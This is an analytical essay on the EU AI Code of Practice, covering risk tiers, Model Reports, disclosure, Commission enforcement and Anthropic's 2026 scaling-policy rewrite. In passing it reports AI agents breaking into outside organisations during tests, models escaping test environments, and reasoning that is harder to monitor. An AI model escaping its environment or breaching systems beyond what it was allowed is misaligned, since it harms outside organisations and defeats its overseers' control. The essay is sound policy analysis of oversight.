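| Third draft, March 2025 | A shorter list without discrimination | "Potential consideration" | Only the risks on the obligatory list |
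| Final code, July 2025 | Four, without discrimination | The signatory must consider them and decide whether they are systemic | The four, and any others identified unless tiers are unsuitable |

Critics of the third draft won a concession, because a signatory must now consider discrimination and child sexual abuse material when it compiles its list of systemic risks. Torchio and Goodger welcome the change and say that the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks. That goes too far, since only the four listed risks are certain to count as systemic. The drafters also kept their narrow reading of the Act. An appendix describes being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, so a signatory can consider discrimination, as the code requires, and then exclude it because it is not specific to those capabilities.

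Two signatories with similar models could therefore give opposite answers. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office had insisted that all developers, whether or not they signed, must interpret systemic risk in the same way. It suggested that the list of risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines. The final code ensures a uniform answer only for the four risks it lists.

### How a signatory sets the acceptable level

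Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to define tiers for each risk on the list. Each set of tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, although the signatory may add other factors, such as a model's tendency to deceive or an estimate of the harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so a signatory whose model reaches its top tier for cyberattacks has to define a higher one. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

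A risk that reaches a tier may still be acceptable. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide and which safeguards it will need at each one. It must then justify its approach for each risk and for all of them together. It must apply the criteria with a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the tests, the tests missed some of what it can do, or users get around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, as necessary, and then assess the risk again.

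These duties are firmer than those in the Seoul commitments, but the code does not specify where any tier should lie. The second draft went a little further. It would have required signatories to define a tier at which each risk was unacceptable, at least without appropriate safeguards, to define their tiers "where possible" on a scale that allowed comparison between companies, and to follow any guidance from the AI Office on what level was unacceptable. The final text omits both the common scale and numerical performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already replaced these indicators with stronger reporting commitments.

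Measure 3.4 requires a signatory to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the estimate does not have to be numerical. A word such as "moderate" is sufficient, as is a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact". The code also offers an optional numerical format, with a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. A signatory could therefore measure precisely how well its model answers questions about virology and still describe the resulting risk to the AI Office only as "moderate".

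The code's wording adds to this freedom. Tiers and safety margins must be "appropriate", and the glossary allows a signatory to meet that standard through best practice, defined as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as working best at the time. A signatory may therefore be able to defend a lenient tier by pointing to similar ones at other companies. Other wording limits this freedom by requiring the safety framework as a whole, and the methods for testing models and estimating risk, to be state of the art. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and according to the preamble, appropriate measures will often have to meet that higher standard. But state-of-the-art tests can only establish what a model can do, and industry custom may still strongly influence how much of that capability is considered acceptable.

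Outsiders have no guaranteed part in the decision to proceed. A framework must describe whether and how input from governments and other external actors influences that decision, but a signatory that consults nobody can comply by saying so. The requirement might at least help the AI Office see when outsiders are not involved.

### One score, two decisions

An invented example shows how much depends on the level each company chooses. Two developers, A and B, have models that both score 62 out of 100 on the same test of help with cyberattacks. Each has written a framework under which the risk becomes unacceptable at a certain score unless the developer adds further safeguards. A has set this limit at 50 and B at 80. Both use a safety margin of 10, so each must act if

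*score + margin ≥ limit*

The left-hand side is 72 for both models. This is above A's limit, so A must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then reassess it. It is below B's limit, so B may release its model as it is. Both developers can comply with the code if each has adequately justified its limit.

The limit matters more than the margin here. A would have to act even with no margin, while B would have to act only if it raised its margin to at least 18. A and B both use a margin of 10, so B's could hardly be inadequate under the code if A's is adequate. To challenge B's decision, the AI Office would have to show that the limit of 80 was too high, and it has no official figure for comparison.

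Different limits may be reasonable if, for example, B sells access only to vetted security companies while A offers its model to anyone. But the companies might also face identical circumstances and disagree about how much danger is tolerable. In that case A's caution does little to protect the public, because an attacker can use B's model. In practice, the AI Office would find it even harder to compare the limits, because B need not use the same test as A.

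### Older models as a measure of safety

The code lightens the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one for a particular risk. The signatory picks a safe reference model and compares the new model with it. There must be no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except for small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference, such as in the safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous. If the new model meets these conditions for a risk, the signatory does not have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk. If the model meets them generally, the signatory does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

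This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model can serve as the reference if its developer has completed the code's full assessment, including a decision that the risks are acceptable, and has given the AI Office a Model Report. A model can also qualify if it was on the market before the code appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 without a model card, could qualify this way if Google was offering it in the EU by then. Google knows the model well enough to meet the code's requirement of "sufficient visibility", so the only remaining condition would be that Google had no other reasonable grounds to believe the risks were unacceptable.

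A model can therefore become a safety standard even if no one has applied the code's acceptance criteria to it. The rule has limited effect on the most powerful models, because a new flagship will normally score well above anything on sale in mid-2025. Torchio and Goodger suggest that external assessment could become the norm because companies want each release to stand out. The rule probably matters more for the many lesser models that companies release alongside their flagships. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

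### Can developers grade themselves?

Under the EU code, a signatory sets its own limit on acceptable risk, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has passed. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) concludes that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) is more hopeful and expects the code to push companies towards safer practices. The three main arguments for the code's approach differ in strength.

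Tiers written in advance are harder to relax under pressure to launch. A company with a finished model and a rival about to release another has a strong incentive to decide that a worrying result is tolerable, and a limit it set a year earlier makes that decision harder to justify. The code weakens this protection by letting a signatory confirm its framework as late as two weeks before it places the model on the market, when it may well have seen the test results. The signatory may also update the framework later. Developer A could learn in May that its model scored 62, raise its limit from 50 to 80 and release the model in June.

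A signatory can change its risk limit, but it must record how and why it changed its framework and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it internally. This ensures that the regulator can ask about the change. xAI gave no clear justification in 2025 when it dropped the thresholds in its draft framework, and a signatory that did the same now would be breaking the code.

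The science is immature, which is another reason to let companies choose. Nobody knows how much real damage a given score on a cyberattack test corresponds to, and a number fixed by officials in 2025 could have been badly out of date by 2026. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the code's preamble that finding the most effective methods remains an evolving challenge. This is a good argument against a permanent number in the code, but a weaker one for removing the common scale, which the second draft required only where possible and which the AI Office could have revised as knowledge improved. Better science would not fully settle the matter either. Researchers may one day be able to tell developer B that its limit allows one additional serious attack every ten years, but they cannot tell it whether that is acceptable.

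Defenders of the code can also point out that signatories can still be challenged. The code's opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena notes. It could use those powers to test B's model and argue that a limit of 80 was not appropriate. None of the forums that questioned Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro had such powers.

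How much this matters depends on how the AI Office uses its powers. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. That mostly means checking whether a company followed the procedure and gave reasons. An official who thinks a limit is too high can still argue that the company failed to justify it, but the company will have written both the limit and the reasons, and will usually know far more about the model. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to recruit more technical experts, and contrast its limited staff with the 250 employees of Britain's AI Security Institute.

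### Who answers inside the company

If the company decides what is acceptable, it matters who in the company takes the decision. Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities and describes one way of doing so that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who may hold it | What the holder does |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent body | Oversees how the company manages systemic risk |
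| Ownership | Executives such as the head of research or product | Manages the risks from the models and the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development | Carries out risk assessments and monitors how the company manages risk |
| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit | Tells the board or an independent body whether the arrangements are adequate |

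The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power for the task. It must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which employees can challenge decisions about risk.

Because the framework has to describe how the company has divided these responsibilities, the AI Office should be able to find out whom to question about a release. Separating the roles is also useful because an executive who assesses risk but does not run the product has less reason to play down the risk. But the code does not give the chief risk officer a veto, or require that officer to tell the AI Office when other executives overrule a warning. Such reporting was a central feature of the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

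The code itself also offers little help to an employee who wants to alert the regulator. Torchio and Goodger criticise the drafters for removing whistleblower protections from the final version, which mentions a policy of not retaliating against such employees only as one example of what a healthy risk culture might include. EU whistleblower law applies independently of the code.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives more detailed advice on how signatories should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It analyses the legal text, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist for dividing up the four responsibilities. The AI Office could use such a checklist as a common standard for comparing companies' internal arrangements. The study covers only Commitment 8, so it does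 not address how high a tier may be or how large a safety margin must be.

### A public list of value judgements

Martino Lena proposes a way to expose such choices without having officials make them. She argues that developers present many value judgements as purely technical. One of her examples comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model released in 2026. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so testers measuring its capabilities could not tell from a refusal whether it was able to do the task. OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes.

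That was a cautious choice, because it was more likely to overstate the model's abilities than to miss one. The way refusals are counted can have a large effect. Suppose that the model in the earlier example completed 35 of 100 tasks, refused 27 and failed the rest. It scores 62 if refusals count as successes and 35 if they count as failures. With a margin of 10, developer A would have to act in the first case but could release the model in the second, even though the model and the limit are the same. OpenAI disclosed its choice but, as Martino Lena points out, had no obligation to identify it as more than a technical detail.

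Her other examples are decisions about releases. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its good behaviour. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena accepts that all of these decisions may be defensible, but objects that nothing obliges a company to present them as choices and defend them.

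Under her proposal, the AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers cannot avoid value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Each developer would have to state what it had decided at each point and on what principle. The AI Office could then compare companies and ask why one consistently differed from the others. It could draft a first version of the list from existing public documents.

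The proposal would make developers A and B easier to compare. Their limits of 50 and 80 would appear under the same heading, and B would have to explain why it tolerated more risk than A. Outsiders would no longer have to find the difference by reading two long documents that may use different terms. But the list would not establish which limit was right, and companies could fill it with vague statements of principle unless the AI Office rejected them. It would also do little about a risk such as discrimination if every developer gave the same reason for leaving it out.

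Martino Lena proposes introducing the list in the next revision of the code, which would require signatories' agreement. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but it can only invite signatories to sign an updated text. Signatories may also withdraw at any time, so the companies whose judgements the list would expose would keep some of the bargaining power they had in 2025.

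## What the EU code tells the regulator and what it tells the public

Anyone challenging a developer's judgement about risk needs to know what the developer decided and on what evidence. Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office a detailed, confidential account of both. They have to give the public only a shortened version, and the code leaves them considerable freedom over how much to include.

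### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send the AI Office two main kinds of document, a safety framework and Model Reports. A signatory's framework covers all its models and contains its acceptance criteria. Under Measure 1.4, the Office gets the unredacted framework, and every later update, within five business days of the signatory approving it. A Model Report covers a single model, or several if the signatory can't explain one without the others.

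In Measures 7.1 to 7.5, Samwald and colleagues list what a Model Report must contain. The central requirement is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The signatory must also describe how it decided to go ahead and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might base its case for release on a finding that its model can't break into well-defended networks without expert help. If a later test showed that it can, the developer would have to update the report, and the Office could hold the developer to its own reasoning.

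The signatory must supply all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards, attach any available reports by outside evaluators, and justify its decision if it used no outside evaluators.

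The signatory must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how its future models may differ from current ones. It must report anything that materially changes the wider picture of risk, such as a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. The samples let officials see for themselves what a test looked like, but five are too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that at least one of *n* random samples shows it is

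*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a model tries to break out of its test environment in 1% of runs, five samples would reveal this only about 5% of the time. Officials would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. They can ask for more samples, but they need a reason to ask. Even without a request, the signatory must include particular runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, but this depends on someone at the company recognising those runs as important.

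Signatories may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. This exception could apply to American developers if, for example, US law stopped them from passing on the results of classified tests. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep further records that the Office can request, including a detailed description of the model's architecture and their key decisions about risk.

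### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the code leaves the rest of its content to the signatory.

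| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of risk | The full framework, with the tiers and the reasons for them | A summary of the framework |
| Test results | All relevant results, the methods and at least five random samples per evaluation | A high-level description of the results of the risk assessment |
| Safeguards | A description of all safeguards and the limits of the safety measures | A high-level description |
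| Reasons for going ahead | A detailed justification and the conditions under which it would fail | No specific requirement |
| Plans for the next six months | A high-level description | No specific requirement |
| Deadline for the Model Report or its summary | Release, or up to 15 business days later | None |

The code's wording probably requires publication in more than rare cases, though a signatory could argue that it is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full report. A security researcher may notice that a test was too easy, and a company that builds products on the model may need to know its weaknesses. The code's preamble recognises the importance of cooperating with such companies, academics and civil society, and it calls for signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating risk. But the signatory first decides whether a summary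 is necessary, and people who have never seen one are badly placed to argue that it was.

In the earlier invented example, Developer B's model scored 62 on a test of help with cyberattacks, against a limit of 80. B could publish a statement that it had assessed the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, found it moderate and acceptable, and was monitoring users for misuse. That might well pass as a high-level description of the results and safeguards. Readers would learn that B had considered cyberattacks, and could try out the safeguards on the released model, but they wouldn't learn the score, the limit, whether B had raised the limit shortly before release, or how it had counted refusals, all of which the Office should receive.

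The summary could also leave out any risk that B had decided wasn't systemic. If B had considered discrimination and excluded it, the Model Report would have to describe how B identified risks, but the summary would need to cover only the results. The groups that campaigned to keep discrimination on the code's obligatory list might never find out how B had dealt with it.

The drafters strengthened the reporting commitments in the third draft, but under the final code nearly all detailed reporting goes to the AI Office.

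### The dates for one model

Suppose that a signatory places a new flagship model on the market on Monday 1 March 2027. It would have to meet these deadlines:

| Latest date in 2027 | What the signatory must have done |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Approved its framework |
| 22 February | Given the AI Office the unredacted framework |
| 1 March | Given the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version |
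| 22 March | Given the AI Office the full Model Report, if the Office accepted an interim version |
| No date | Published a summary |

The framework may be due much earlier. Once a model has high-impact capabilities, or is likely to have them, its developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's guide, explains that this duty can arise before training ends, because developers plan their computing power in advance. The code gives a signatory four weeks from that notification to approve its framework. A signatory that notified the Commission on 12 October 2026 would have to approve the framework by 9 November and hand it over by 16 November, 15 weeks before the release.

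The Office should therefore know well before release that a model is coming, which dangers the company tests for and what limits it has set. It may also have read about the company's plans in the report on an earlier model. It can act on this knowledge because the Commission can evaluate models before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The claim is closer to the truth for test results. A signatory may release a model hours after delivering its Model Report, because the code requires no waiting period or approval. If the Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must contain the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider picture of risk, but it needn't contain the test results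 or the samples. Officials could then wait three weeks for the evidence they need to check those reasons, while customers are already using the model.

Notice of a late change to the limits could also reach the Office after the release. If the signatory loosened its acceptance criteria on Friday 26 February, it would have five business days, until Friday 5 March, to send the updated framework. It would still have to justify its decision in the Model Report or the interim version, so the Office could at least ask about the change.

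After the release, the signatory must update the Model Report if it has reason to believe its justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, here by 1 September 2027. It may skip that update if, for example, the model hasn't changed or the signatory will release a more capable one within a month.

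### Models in use inside the company

Most of these dates count from the day a model goes on the market, but a company may use a model internally long before that. If the same developer's staff began using the new model to write code or run experiments on 1 September 2026, the Office might not receive a Model Report until six months later. Until then, the Office would have the notification, the framework and perhaps a general description of the company's plans in an older report.

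The code partly covers this period. A signatory promises to assess risk throughout a model's life, to run lighter tests at points it chooses, and to use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. But it needs to complete the full assessment only before it markets the model, and the Model Report describes internal use after the fact. If the signatory never markets the model, the code sets no date for reporting on it.

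This gap matters most for loss of control, because a model can escape from its developer's systems even if it has no customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests.

Whether the AI Act covers such tests is disputed. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the tests fall under the Act's research exemption. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, points to Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks linked to the models'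 development.

If the exemption covered everything before marketing, the duty about development would apply to very little, which supports the Commission's position. But a developer could reply that the exemption would have little effect if the duty covered every experiment. While the question remains open, the code's promises about internal use depend heavily on the companies' willingness to keep them, because the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act itself.

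### What a reader can check

Companies sometimes publish more than the code's minimum, as OpenAI did when it disclosed how it counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals. In July 2026, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI also outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Such an outline helps readers learn which practices a company claims to follow, but they would need the kind of evidence that goes into a Model Report to find out whether it followed them for a particular model.

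A reader who has a company's system card and published framework can usually check

- which risks the company mentions and which it leaves out;
- whether its thresholds have changed since the previous public version;
- whether the safeguards on the released model withstand simple attempts to get around them.

The same reader usually can't check

- whether the company ran other tests with worse results;
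- whether typical samples from a test support the published score;
- whether the company gave the AI Office the same reasons for the release as it gave the public.

Readers also can't count on getting these documents in time. Google signed the code after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but another late model card wouldn't clearly break Measure 10.2. Google would, however, have to give the AI Office at least an interim Model Report by the day of the release.

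Companies have also been slow to publish the summary of training content that the Act requires. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including through this summary. Some may have been waiting for the Commission's powers to take effect. Even so, their hesitation makes it doubtful that companies will publish much under Measure 10.2, which requires a summary only where necessary.

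### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists the signatories on its website, but their number doesn't show how many owe Model Reports. The safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Many signatories, such as Pleias, Fastweb and Aleph Alpha, are much smaller than OpenAI or Google and may never release a model that the chapter covers. None of the large Chinese developers are on the list.

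xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has promised the AI Office the same reports as OpenAI or Google. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, that it would not sign. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, calls the refusal categorical and reports that the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that stay out. The Act itself still applies to Meta, but the code's deadlines and its list of contents for a Model Report do not. The Commission may eventually learn as much about Meta's models as about Google's, but it may have to ask for each piece of information. Meta has not given the public even the code's conditional promise of a summary.

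Signatories also gain some influence over how the code works in practice. They have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure companies apply the code consistently. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, gives up that influence but avoids committing to the code's detailed procedures.

### The Commission's powers

The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, it expected developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office's technical staff. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to compel them to cooperate.

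The Commission's mildest power is to request information under Article 91 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 91* page explains that the AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the company. A request must then state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model and require corrective measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

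The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to Mondaq, a website that carries articles by law firms, the same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission can examine a model. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer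 in the past year.

If a model threatens serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep the model off the market on a provisional finding that the company has broken the Act. These powers partly make up for the lack of a waiting period in the code. But officials would have to recognise the danger quickly, perhaps from a report that reached them on the day of the release.

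The AI Office may not have enough staff to evaluate advanced models. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, has acknowledged that these models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes considerable expertise and time.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in dealings with the Office. Mätzler considers the requests' title, "Simple request for information", misleading.

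More than 30 companies received requests, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had questioned about ten companies with the most advanced models on safety and about 20 others on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One of them, Constantin reports, was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how external evaluation should work.

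At first the Commission didn't name the recipients of its requests. Virkkunen said only that it hadn't written to some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) by Nemko Digital, a compliance company. On 9 October she confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. The requests to Chinese companies show that the Commission can question developers that stay out of the code. On the same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

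OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. Constantin writes, citing Euronews, that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg reports that the Commission asked both companies in October for details of the breaches and asked whether these had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, but the Commission does not appear to have confirmed this date.

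In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies. It had not yet penalised any developer over the incidents. Formal proceedings can end in a fine, but a company first has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

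In these events the AI Office questioned companies and rejected an inadequate account, which is more than any forum achieved in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public could follow little of it. The companies' replies are confidential, and Bloomberg's sources spoke anonymously because the plans were confidential too. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission even declined to comment on which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

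### The case for confidentiality

Preventing misuse is the best reason to keep parts of a Model Report secret. The report may describe how testers got around a safeguard, or include samples in which the model gives useful help with a weapon. Attackers could exploit such details before the developer can fix the weakness. But this argument doesn't cover the whole report, because an attacker gains little from knowing that developer B set its limit at 80, who tested the model, or why B considered the remaining risk acceptable.

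Companies also have legitimate commercial secrets. A Model Report covers training methods, techniques that make models more efficient and plans for the next six months, all of which would interest a competitor. If companies had to publish these plans, they would probably describe them so vaguely that the AI Office would learn less too.

A third argument is that companies will be more candid with a regulator that keeps their information confidential. An engineer may be more willing to admit doubts about a test if journalists and rival companies won't read them. The code supports this by placing everything that signatories send to the Office under the Act's confidentiality rules, and by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

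The evidence that confidentiality makes developers more candid is weak so far. Larger developers hesitated to share information with the AI Office in early 2026, and the Office later judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. Confidentiality clearly didn't make the companies candid, though they might have been even less forthcoming without it. The Office depends less on their goodwill now that it can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers, but it still needs them to be candid about problems that officials don't know to ask about.

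None of these arguments addresses the need for someone to watch the regulator. If the AI Office accepted a lenient limit or failed to read a report carefully, outsiders would struggle to find out. The European Parliament can question the Commission, but its members would need to know which decisions to ask about. Employees could tell the Office what their company had concealed from it, and Mätzler notes that the Office has set up a whistleblower tool. That wouldn't help if the Office already had the information and failed to act on it.

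The European Commission's rules for formal proceedings show how a regulator can protect secrets without letting the company decide what stays secret. Under the implementing act, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version without the secret parts and briefly describe what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets. After giving notice, it can also publish information over the company's objections if there is an overriding interest in disclosure.

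Under Measure 10.2, a signatory decides what to remove from its public summary and doesn't have to mark or explain the gaps. If signatories had to do both, B could still conceal how testers had defeated its safeguards, but readers would know that B had left out its limit and could ask why. But someone would have to review B's explanations, probably the same 40 people who read the Model Reports.

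## Anthropic's rewriting of its own safety policy in 2026

Anthropic has signed the EU code, but its best-known safety promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote alone and can change without a regulator's approval. In the first version, published in September 2023, it promised to stop developing or releasing more powerful models whenever its safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with much narrower ones.

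### What Anthropic promised from 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level combined a capability threshold with safeguards. A model would reach the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded on half of a list of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

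Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security that made theft by non-state attackers unlikely. It would not release the model until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. If it couldn't meet these conditions in time, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy, and welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

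In its 2023 policy, Anthropic gave almost no weight to rivals' behaviour, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

By May 2025 the rules were more detailed. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would apply stronger safeguards, as though the model had crossed it. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause the training of any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

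### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differs from version 2.2 on nearly every point that matters for accountability:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Restrict or withdraw the model and pause training | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Helping people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
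| Helping expert teams to make such weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but not yet defined | ASL-3 safeguards for a wider range of uses; stronger security is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automating AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being the work of an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
| Notice to the US government | When a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | No such promise |
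| Staff reports of breaches | Anthropic periodically publishes information about them | Anthropic tells the board about serious ones and may tell the public |
| Regular public reports | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports at release | A Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |
| Published outside review of the company's reasoning | Not required | Required in narrow circumstances |

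Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that the company also stopped listing radiological and nuclear weapons without explaining why.

### When Anthropic would still wait

Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

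Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two competitors are just behind it, one with strong safeguards and one with weak ones. Anthropic may go ahead, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors have strong safeguards. Doubt now allows the company to proceed, the opposite of its effect in 2025, because the company must wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

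A model also counts as highly capable only if it can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If a model could help experts design a new biological weapon but couldn't accelerate AI research that much, Anthropic would not have to wait, even if the company had a large lead. In April 2026 the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its executives.

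Anthropic's earlier policies had already made some allowance for competitors. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version permitted looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

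OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind stated more loosely in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt the measures only if other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify what would trigger a change, nor did it promise to announce one.

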